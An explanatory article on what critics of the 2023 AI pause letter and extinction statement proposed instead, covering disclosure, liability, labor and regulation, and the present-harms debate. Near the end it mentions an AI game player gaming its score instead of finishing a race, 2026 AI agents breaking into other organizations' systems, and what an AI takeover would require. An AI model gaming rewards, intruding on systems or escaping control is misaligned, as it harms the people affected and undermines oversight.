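# What critics proposed instead of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

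## The two 2023 statements and the people who answered them

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), and well-known scientists and executives signed them. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A number of researchers rejected both warnings, including some whose work the Future of Life Institute had cited in support of its warning. These critics disagreed on some points, but they all wanted laws about what AI companies were already doing. Their proposals covered disclosure, liability and labor, and some critics also wanted companies to prove a system safe before releasing it.

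### Language models and a few other terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) define language models as systems trained to estimate how likely a character, word or string is, given the text around it. The developer runs huge quantities of text through the program, compares each prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) to make its predictions slightly better. To write a paragraph, the finished model computes a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

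Google's 2019 language model BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, built a year later, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. Kahn (2020) explained in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* that such models could also summarize a document or answer questions about it, whereas developers had previously needed to train separate software for each skill. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few months after its chatbot ChatGPT. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, GPT-4 could hold a human-like conversation, compose songs and summarize long documents, and rival companies were rushing to launch similar products.

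Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. People often treat it as a rough measure of the model's power.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that the effect of our actions on the far future is a key moral priority. The two ideas often go together, because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. But someone can fear extinction without being a longtermist, since it would also kill everyone now alive.

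### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofit groups. The staff asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent oversight, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

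The institute also wanted faster work on governance, and its list was long:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

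Watermarking and liability would both turn up among the critics' counterproposals as well, so the quarrel was never about every item in the letter.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the critics, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that most researchers regard training compute as a good stand-in for power, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. A regulator could measure compute, though the institute did not specify the threshold.

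Besides Bengio and Russell, the prominent signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist John Hopfield. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and 31,810 by August 2026. A few early signatures were fake, including one in the name of the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and the institute then introduced checks. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the Musk Foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

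The letter begins with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, and a footnote lists twelve works as evidence. One is the 2021 Stochastic Parrots paper, whose listed authors objected to the institute's use of their work.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Emily M. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major, also a linguist, worked too. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who had helped show that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of color, and who co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field. She and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team until late 2020. Mitchell appears on the paper under a joke name, "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The acknowledgments explain that seven people did the work and that some removed their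 names because their employer required it.

One of the paper's four main arguments is about environmental harm. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one language system, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That estimate is at the high end, since a single training run of BERT took roughly the energy of a flight across America. They objected to the unfairness as much as to the amount of emissions, because the people of the Maldives may lose their islands to the sea and nobody was building large models in their language.

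Bender and colleagues also objected to undocumented training data. Developers were collecting text from the web faster than anyone could describe it, which the paper calls "documentation debt". Without a record of the data, nobody can trace a harmful output to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. They proposed that developers set a budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as that budget covers.

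The argument about bias starts with the source of the training text. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can worsen the bias. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably removed much of what gay and transgender people write about themselves. Testing the finished model doesn't fully solve the problem, because some automated tools for measuring abusive language rated sentences as more abusive when they merely mentioned marginalized groups.

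The fourth argument gave the paper its title. People who read fluent text assume that someone meant something by it. According to the paper, a language model strings words together based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers may then trust text that nobody is responsible for. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook greeting "good morning" into "attack them".

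The paper's claim that models understand nothing is the most open to challenge. It rests partly on experiments in which researchers removed misleading cues from test questions and found no understanding behind the high scores, and partly on a theoretical argument that text alone supplies form without meaning. Models have become far more capable since then, and the theoretical argument is still disputed. The paper's point about responsibility does not depend on whether models understand. If a company's product presents a man's greeting to the police as a threat of violence, it matters who answers for the error, whether or not the product understood the greeting.

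"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) was written for fellow researchers. It recommended that they weigh costs before building, document data and imagine failures in advance. It mentioned regulation only briefly, in a question about whether policy could govern the use of such models. Two years later, its listed authors wrote about what the law should require.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

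By the time the paper appeared in March 2021, Gebru and Mitchell had both left Google. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in late November 2020, the Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru in a video meeting to retract the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. According to Vice, Gebru said she would remove her name if Google met conditions that included explaining how it had reviewed the paper. If Google refused, they would agree on a date for her to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, accusing the company of paying lip service to diversity. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out.

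Google gave a different account. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told employees by email that she had offered her resignation and Google had accepted it. Both accounts could arise because her offer to leave was conditional. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that Dean also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on how to reduce the problems it described. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

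Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that she had used automated software to search her email for examples of discrimination against Gebru, and that the company had locked her out of its network five weeks before firing her. Google accused her in a statement of moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data off its systems.

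Kahn pointed out that other researchers had already made many of the paper's criticisms, and that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had discussed bias and environmental harm at some length. But Google was using BERT in its search engine and had a commercial interest in other companies adopting it. Nobody outside Google can say which consideration decided the matter. Still, two people whose job was to criticize Google's technology from within had lost that job in under three months, and this probably did not raise the critics' confidence in companies that police themselves.

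### The reply to the pause letter

Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI independently of the large technology companies. On 17 March 2023, DAIR hosted an online anniversary event for the paper that drew about 3,300 people. On 31 March, it published the four listed authors' reply to the pause letter.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the Future of Life Institute's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they associated the institute with a future in which people colonize space and "create trillions of digital people". The pause letter contains none of this. Its concerns are propaganda, lost jobs and loss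 of control, so the charge is about the outlook of the organization behind it. Gebru, Bender and colleagues wanted regulators to require transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labor practices.

Tegmark replied through Reuters that citing a work only implies that its authors endorse the one sentence, not the whole letter. Even by that standard, the citation fits badly. Bender and colleagues had warned of serious harm to society, but the sentence is about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and they had spent much of their paper denying that language models understand anything.

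Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also objected to the footnote's use of her work, but for a different reason. She had argued that existing AI could worsen existential risks such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions, and that "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization that studies the power of large technology companies, stresses that these companies largely control the biggest models because few others can afford the computing power and data. The Stochastic Parrots paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic meeting on the social effects of computing.

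### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on AI risk, published the extinction statement, titled *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept the text to one sentence because it thought people had difficulty voicing concern about the most severe risks.

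More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the day of its release, according to Roose's (2023) *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which language models run, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute does not list any of the three executives among the pause letter's prominent signers. One reason may be that the pause would have stopped their next large training runs, while the extinction statement commits signers to no measure.

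Bender answered the same day. In a post that Goudarzi (2023) quotes, she compared the signers to people who shout about a monster to distract from their own conduct, and listed data theft, energy use and bias as examples.

### Four questions for any proposal

A warning differs from a rule, and proposals that sound alike can restrict quite different conduct. Rules can differ in whom they bind, what triggers them, what they forbid or discourage, and who enforces them.

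Suppose a government wants people to eat less trans fat, an industrial fat that damages the heart. It could require a label on packaged food or ban the sale of any food that contains trans fat.

| Question | Labeling rule | Sales ban |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Makers of packaged food | Everyone who sells food |
| What triggers it? | Putting a package with trans fat on the market | Selling any food with trans fat |
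| What does it forbid or make costly? | Leaving off the label; honest makers may also lose customers | Every sale, with or without a label |
| Who enforces it? | Inspectors who compare labels with samples | Inspectors who test samples and remove goods |

A biscuit maker who prints the label can keep selling as many biscuits as people will buy, but the ban would force the maker to change the recipe or stop selling them. The labeling rule doesn't cover a café that fries doughnuts in trans fat and sells them loose, because it sells no packages, but the ban would. Neither would apply to someone who fries doughnuts at home for the family.

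## What the critics asked for, document by document

The critics answered the pause letter and the extinction statement in several short texts during 2023. All of them mix accusations with requests, some much more precise than others. One group wanted the European Union to drop a particular exception from a draft law, while another mainly wanted politicians and journalists to consult different people.

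### Four demands in the reply to the pause letter

Gebru, Bender and colleagues spent most of their reply of 31 March 2023 arguing with the Future of Life Institute. But one passage, which Coldewey (2023) quotes in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, is about the law, and the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* adds a point about labor. They wanted regulation to ensure that:

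- people can always tell when they have come across synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound or video that a machine generated
- organizations that build generative systems document and disclose their training data and their models' architecture, which is the design of the network they train
- builders answer for what their systems produce
- companies stop exploiting workers

The disclosure demand went further than the 2021 paper, in which Bender and colleagues had advised other researchers to document their data. Now they wanted the law to require developers to document their data and show the record to others. They didn't specify who should see it or how much detail it should contain. A developer could write that it had used text from public websites, or it could list every page it had copied. Only the list would help a novelist find out whether the developer had used her books.

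The critics asked that people be able to tell when they are seeing synthetic media, but didn't specify a method. They said they had already proposed watermarks in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But a watermark that only special software can read would not meet their standard, because someone scrolling past a fake photograph would still not know it was fake.

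The demand for accountability is unclear about whom it covers and what it requires. Gebru, Bender and colleagues put the burden of making tools safe on companies that "build and deploy" generative systems, but concluded only that builders should answer for the outputs. If a clinic adds another company's chatbot to its website and the chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, the developer would be accountable, but it is unclear whether the clinic would be too. Being accountable could mean paying a fine, compensating the patient or just explaining in public what went wrong.

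They said least about labor. Their list of present harms, which PC Gamer reproduces, combines "worker exploitation and massive data theft" in one item. DAIR's *The Exploited Labor Behind AI* explains the connection. AI companies use the work of artists and writers without consent or pay, and the industry also relies on refugees and gig workers to label, rate or filter training data under exploitative conditions. Labor law could protect these data workers, but the artists and writers have no employment contract with the developers, so they would need copyright law or something like it.

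The same list of harms includes the concentration of power in a few hands, which none of the four demands would do much to reduce. They also wouldn't limit the size of a model. If all four had become law in April 2023, OpenAI could have immediately started training a system far larger than GPT-4, as long as it disclosed its data and design, labeled the system's output, took responsibility for the harm and treated its workers properly.

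Three days after the DAIR statement, the research institute Data & Society published its own response, *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023). The institute wanted government, rather than the industry, to set rules that started from people's rights. Its one concrete suggestion was to give legal force to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House's science office had issued in October 2022. Under the blueprint's five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, provide notice and an explanation, and leave people a human to turn to. The White House had published these principles only as nonbinding guidance. As law, they would bind many organizations that the DAIR demands would not, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with a simple formula and generates no text or images.

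Data & Society also accused the pause letter's signers of assuming that the industry should write its own benchmarks. This is partly right, since the AI labs would have helped write the safety protocols, but the Future of Life Institute also wanted new regulators and, if necessary, a government moratorium.

### Duties for developers in the European AI Act

The critics' most detailed text concerns the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in April 2023. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal attached most duties to particular uses. Software that screens job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, so its provider had to document it and meet other requirements. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer had no such duties. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to give these developers some duties. But a developer could avoid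 them by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

A small firm might buy access to a developer's language model and build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool might rank women lower because of patterns in the model's training text. The Commission's draft would have held the small firm responsible, even though it never saw that text. The Council's version would also have given the developer duties, unless the developer had told customers in its manual not to use the model for hiring or any other high-risk purpose.

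*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) objected to both versions. It proposed making developers responsible for their data and design, and deployers responsible for the setting in which they use the model. Developers' duties would begin when they collect, clean and label data, and continue through testing and release.

Their argument depends on who can fix a problem. The firm that built the hiring tool usually can't inspect the training data, whereas the developer chose the data and often has plenty of money. Some faults also appear in every product built on a model. For example, models have produced hate speech and repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training text. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues concluded that only changes to the model itself can address such harms. That is too strong, because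 a deployer can filter out phone numbers before a customer sees them. But each deployer would have to build its own filter, while the developer could remove the numbers from the training data once.

They compared the exception for disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data. If developers could avoid responsibility by adding a sentence to a manual, they would have little reason to check anything before release.

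They also opposed a law that covered only chatbots and image generators. Their definition would have included any model that people can adapt to a variety of high-risk uses, including statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data or allocate welfare benefits. The pause would not have applied to these statistical models, even if they wrongly denied people benefits, because the Future of Life Institute wanted to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

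Their last point is a warning about testing. Developers often test a model against a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or images with known answers. A facial recognition system can score well on the whole set and still do much worse on racial and gender minorities. Researchers had agreed on very few tests for text generators. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues therefore wanted lawmakers to avoid endorsing narrow tests, which could turn regulation into a "superficial checkbox exercise", and to consult civil society and independent researchers before setting any standard.

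The critics also wanted "rigorous diligence, validation, and scrutiny" before release. This is hard to regulate because a developer can't know whether it has been rigorous enough until someone defines what that means. Documentation is easier to define, and the critics pointed to existing formats such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance in a standard way.

Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute and one of the brief's signers, used the checkbox phrase again after a US Senate hearing at which many speakers proposed licenses for AI. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she said companies would get their license and carry on as before, without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong". So she was not against checking systems before release, but she doubted that a license would achieve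 much if its holder could avoid paying for the damage it caused.

### Signatures from both sides

More than 60 people signed the European brief, including some who worried a great deal about extinction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety signed it the month before his organization published the extinction statement. He had also told Reuters that he agreed with the pause letter, according to Fox Business. Other signatories included David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, who is known for his work on existential risk, and six researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British group that works on the risks of advanced AI.

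Their signatures are good evidence that people could support the proposals for Europe without dismissing the risk of extinction. Someone who fears that a future model will escape human control has as much reason as Gebru to want its developer to document and test it before release. The proposals were also specific, and the signers could have refused to sign over any one of them.

The executive committee of FAccT, the conference where the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared, issued a statement that more than 250 members of the FAccT community signed. They include Gebru and two researchers who have studied bias in facial recognition, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley. Krueger also signed, along with Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential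 Risk, and Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who has written about how AI could cause human extinction. Other signatories include some employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Salesforce.

This agreement means less than it seems to, because the statement proposes no specific measure. The signers wrote that their field's research already shows how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems to protect democracy and human rights, and they asked policymakers to use those tools fully, but they didn't name the tools. People who favored a pause and people who opposed one could both sign. The signers also referred to harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", which could cover both a biased welfare formula and a machine far more intelligent than any human.

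### Who should have a say

Other critics wanted to change who influences the rules. Sixteen women and non-binary people "of the global majority" (roughly, people who are not white) signed the *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* of 8 May 2023 from Free Press, an American group that campaigns on media and technology. The signers included Gebru; Safiya Noble, who wrote a book on racism in search engines; and Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation.

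Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the week before and warned about AI's dangers. When CNN asked him about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, he said that her concerns were not as "existential" as his. The signers replied that some people already face existential risk, including refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border systems and people who lose access to financial services because of biased software. The signers and Hinton used the word differently. Losing asylum can cost a person her life, but it does not threaten humanity's survival, and a law that fixed asylum decisions might do nothing about the danger Hinton had in mind.

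Their requests are the same under either meaning. They asked journalists and policymakers to draw on a wider range of experts and to seek guidance from the communities that technology harms most. This would not directly restrict AI companies. To make it a rule, a legislature would have to decide whom a government agency must consult, at what stage, and what happens if the agency ignores them. American agencies already have to publish most proposed regulations and accept comments from anyone, but refugees generally can't afford lawyers to write their comments, as large companies can.

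Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wanted the public to have a say in whether companies should build some systems at all. Their essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, came out on the same day as the extinction statement. Seth Lazar is a philosopher who sat on FAccT's executive committee, Jeremy Howard works at fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, and Arvind Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who had signed the European brief. They also wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and could deal with new ones, and more influence for groups missing from the statement's signers. They supported the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete.

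In their most radical suggestion, Lazar and colleagues asked "whether there is, anywhere, a democratic majority" for creating godlike AI. A public that did not want such systems might ban them for good, which would be much stricter than the pause of at least six months that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for. Lazar and colleagues did not explain who would vote, or how a law could describe the forbidden systems before anyone had built one.

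Lazar and colleagues also challenged the signers to act on their beliefs. If company leaders really thought that existing systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they wrote, the companies should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. They suspected that most of the signers thought runaway AI was still a long way off.

### What the Future of Life Institute wanted from governments

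The Future of Life Institute, like its critics, proposed laws. In April 2023, its *Policymaking in the Pause* expanded the measures in the pause letter into seven recommendations, which the institute wanted governments to adopt whether or not the laboratories paused. The pause letter and the DAIR statement had both raised liability and synthetic media, but *Policymaking in the Pause* is far more specific about liability than the DAIR statement.

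The institute wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm their systems caused even if they had been careful. It also wanted joint and several liability where a developer had authorized the deployer's use, so that an injured person could claim the full amount from either. In the clinic example, the patient could sue the developer or the clinic, and the two could argue afterwards over who should bear the cost. Gebru, Bender and colleagues had criticized the institute's outlook for ignoring present harm, but the institute proposed a clearer rule on compensation for harm than they had.

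The institute and its critics both wrote about watermarks, but they meant different things. The institute wanted governments to require a watermark in the model itself, for example in its parameters, so that a developer could trace a stolen copy. Someone had leaked Meta's language model LLaMA the month before, and Meta had not found out who. Such a mark helps a company take legal action against the leaker, but it doesn't help anyone recognize a fake photograph. For that purpose, the institute recommended research, technical standards, and laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves.

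A law that covered only conversations with chatbots would also cover less than Gebru, Bender and colleagues wanted. If a man asked ChatGPT for a condolence letter, copied it out and sent it to a friend, the law would not apply because she had not talked to a chatbot, but she would have received synthetic text without knowing it.

Several of the institute's other recommendations have no counterpart in the DAIR statement. It wanted accredited outside auditors to certify general-purpose systems, and systems trained with large amounts of compute, before deployment. It wanted governments to give developers access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment, and it suggested that software in the chips could alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. National AI agencies would decide which systems to oversee and would record accidents, such as the arrest of an innocent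 person because of facial recognition.

Some of the brief reads like ordinary consumer protection. The institute worried, for example, that a developer could design a chatbot to favor a particular airline when someone asks it to book a flight. It wanted companies at least to disclose such conflicts of interest, and ideally to have a duty to put the user first.

| Demand | DAIR statement | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute's policy brief |
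|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training the largest models | No | For at least six months | Repeats the call |
| Mark synthetic media | Always clear to the audience | Watermarks and records of origin | Research, standards and chatbot disclosure |
| Make companies answer for harm | Builders accountable for outputs | Liability, without details | Strict liability for many developers |
| Disclose training data and architecture | Yes | No | No |
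| End exploitative labor practices | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits and certification | No | Yes | Compulsory before deployment |
| Oversee computing power | No | Track large pools of it | Risk assessment before access |
| Create AI regulators | No | Yes | Yes, in each country |
| Fund technical safety research | No | Yes | Yes, including a quarter of any national AI laboratory's resources |

The Future of Life Institute's brief opens with a quotation from Catelijne Muller, a member of the EU's expert group on AI, who complained that nobody outside the companies knows what these systems are trained on. Surprisingly, none of the brief's seven recommendations deals with her complaint directly, though a national agency might do so through its power to set reporting requirements. The institute also left out the treatment of workers, even though its FAQ page acknowledged AI's "adverse impact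 on labor", as Fox Business noted.

These omissions fit what each side was worried about. A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous system before it exists has to know who is assembling thousands of chips. That information doesn't help a novelist who suspects that a company has copied her books, because she needs to see the training data.

### Which demands could become law

The European objection to disclaimers came closest to a finished rule because the EU already had a draft to amend, the AI Act. Legislators could delete the exception for disclaimers, and the rest of the Act would set out who had duties, when those duties began and who enforced them.

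Chatbot disclosure was nearly as simple, and California had enacted such a law in 2018. The wider demand that people should always recognize synthetic media is harder to write into law. A legislature would have to decide whether the duty falls on the company that makes an image generator, the person who posts the image or the website that displays it, and whether a portrait counts as synthetic media if a phone has smoothed the skin.

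The demand for disclosure specifies who must disclose what, but lawmakers would still have to decide who sees it. If developers had to publish everything, rivals could copy their designs. If only a regulator saw the record, a novelist would have to rely on the regulator to look for her books in it.

Ordinary courts could hold companies accountable for outputs, but the law would have to settle whether an injured person must prove that the company was careless. The Future of Life Institute answered that question in its brief, but Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not. The principles that Data & Society wanted to enact would need similar choices, and a legislature would also have to create the "real enforcement power" that Data & Society asked for.

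The labor demand is further from being ready to write into law, because an inspector can't judge whether a practice is "exploitative" without a standard. A legislature could set a minimum wage for data workers, limit the hours they spend viewing violent material, or require developers to get consent before using a writer's work. A company might comply with one of these rules and break the other two. Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not choose among them.

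Some of the requests are only aims. Gebru, Bender and colleagues wanted "machines that work for us", as PC Gamer quotes them, and Lazar and colleagues wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle. Legislators could agree with both aims and still support very different laws, such as a ban on general-purpose models or a requirement to label synthetic photographs.

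## The argument that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Many of the critics did more than offer their proposals alongside the Future of Life Institute's. They argued that warnings about extinction did damage of their own, by drawing attention away from what AI companies were already doing. Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender made the fullest case for this in August 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Put in order, their argument has four premises:

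1. AI products already harm people, and the harm is traceable to companies.
2. The systems that people fear are imaginary, or companies exaggerate them.
3. The public and its regulators can only attend to so much, so concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harm.
4. Talk of extinction serves the AI companies.

Hanna and Bender concluded that governments should regulate the harm that existing systems do.

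Bender held the same position three years later. In September 2026, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney complained in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that policymakers "who should know better" were falling for Big Tech's story. They repeated a line from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* that calls the evidence for extinction scenarios thin or even nonexistent. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender said that regulators needed to pay attention to "the real harms", according to The Seattle Focal's *UW's Emily Bender* (2026). She mentioned harm to workers, the environment, schools and health care.

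### Harm that AI already does

Hanna and Bender's list includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Bender's (2026) encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen families for its child welfare system. Such tools draw on records of state-provided mental health care, so the data include a poor mother's visits to a public therapist but not a rich mother's visits to one she pays for herself. The article also describes translators who lost translation work after ChatGPT appeared and were then offered work correcting machine translations. This paid less than translating from scratch but wasn't correspondingly easier.

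Nobody in this dispute denies that such harm is real. On its FAQ page, the Future of Life Institute called discrimination, misinformation, damage to labor and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning". It added that it had supported the EU's AI Act and a proposed European directive on liability.

Tracing the harm to a company is harder, as Bender's own article explains. It cites four obstacles that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: many people contribute to a system, software licenses deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people are tempted to blame the computer. The article also borrows M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame because he was nearest to the accident, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car. A man arrested because of a false face match may not know whether the officer, the department or the software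 company is at fault.

This complicates the premise but supports the critics' demands. If it were already clear which company had caused which harm, there would be less need to make developers disclose their data or to write new rules on who is responsible for a system's output.

### Three claims about the feared systems

In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender called the idea of all-powerful machines destroying humanity a "fantasy". They also compared language models to enormous versions of the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers any question with a random stock phrase. Their dismissal combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false: AI systems will not become highly capable, they do not understand or feel anything, and they pose no risk of taking over.

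The claim about capability is now out of date. In 2023, Hanna and Bender wrote that language models could not reason. They also dismissed OpenAI's report that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, because OpenAI would not let anyone inspect that data. The objection was fair at the time, since GPT-4 may have been trained on the problems used to test it.

The objection doesn't apply to an unsolved mathematical problem, since no training data can contain a proof that nobody has found. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the company's research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, who posed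 the problem with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof-checking program Lean had certified the proof and human experts had worked through it.

Exam scores have risen quickly too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, in a paper of the same name, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

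Models still do some jobs badly. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* says that the models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. But a system can do research tasks badly and still be highly capable.

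Bender argues in her 2026 article that claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite sets of test questions. Without a theory of how the system reaches its answers, she thinks, "reasoning" may just be how testers interpret a program that repeatedly picks a likely next word. This is a good reason to be careful with exam scores, but it applies less to a proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

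Bender also argues that "AI" doesn't name one technology. Companies apply the word to chess programs, chatbots, protein research and software that supposedly recognizes criminals from photographs, and the chatbot's fluency makes the rest look more credible. Lawmakers should take this seriously, because a language model's success in mathematics is no evidence that a police department's face scanner works. But Bender also describes all these systems as built for a single purpose, which no longer fits language models, since the same model can translate a letter, write software and work on a proof.

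The claim that these systems don't understand or feel anything is harder to test. Bender still argues, as the Stochastic Parrots paper did, that people automatically imagine a mind behind fluent text, even when a machine produced it. ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

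ELIZA is good evidence that people see minds where there are none, but weaker evidence about today's models, which work differently and can do far more. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, call them "fundamentally different from human cognition". That may be true, but a different process might still amount to understanding. If understanding an idea means using it correctly in new situations, a model's new proof is some evidence of understanding. The proof is no evidence if understanding requires conscious experience, just as a calculator's correct answer doesn't show that it feels anything.

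*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the Future of Life Institute, which argues that the risk from AI lies in its competence and comes "not from how it feels, but what it does". The paper gives the example of a racing game in which a designer tells the AI player to maximize its score, and it drives in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, without ever finishing the course. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), told Struckman and Kupiec that a designer can't know in advance which solution such a system will find. This would be more serious if the system controlled a company's bank accounts.

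Besides competent AI systems, a takeover would require companies to give those systems wide access, the systems to pursue aims that conflict with people's, and people to miss this or fail to stop it. A proof about quantum computers doesn't show that any of that will happen, and the cases of AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems in 2026 fall far short of a takeover. But a lack of feeling doesn't rule out a takeover either. In an earlier survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Such answers are guesses, but they make it hard to call the danger imaginary, and a 5% chance of human extinction would justify a lot of caution.

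### Does worry about extinction displace other worries?

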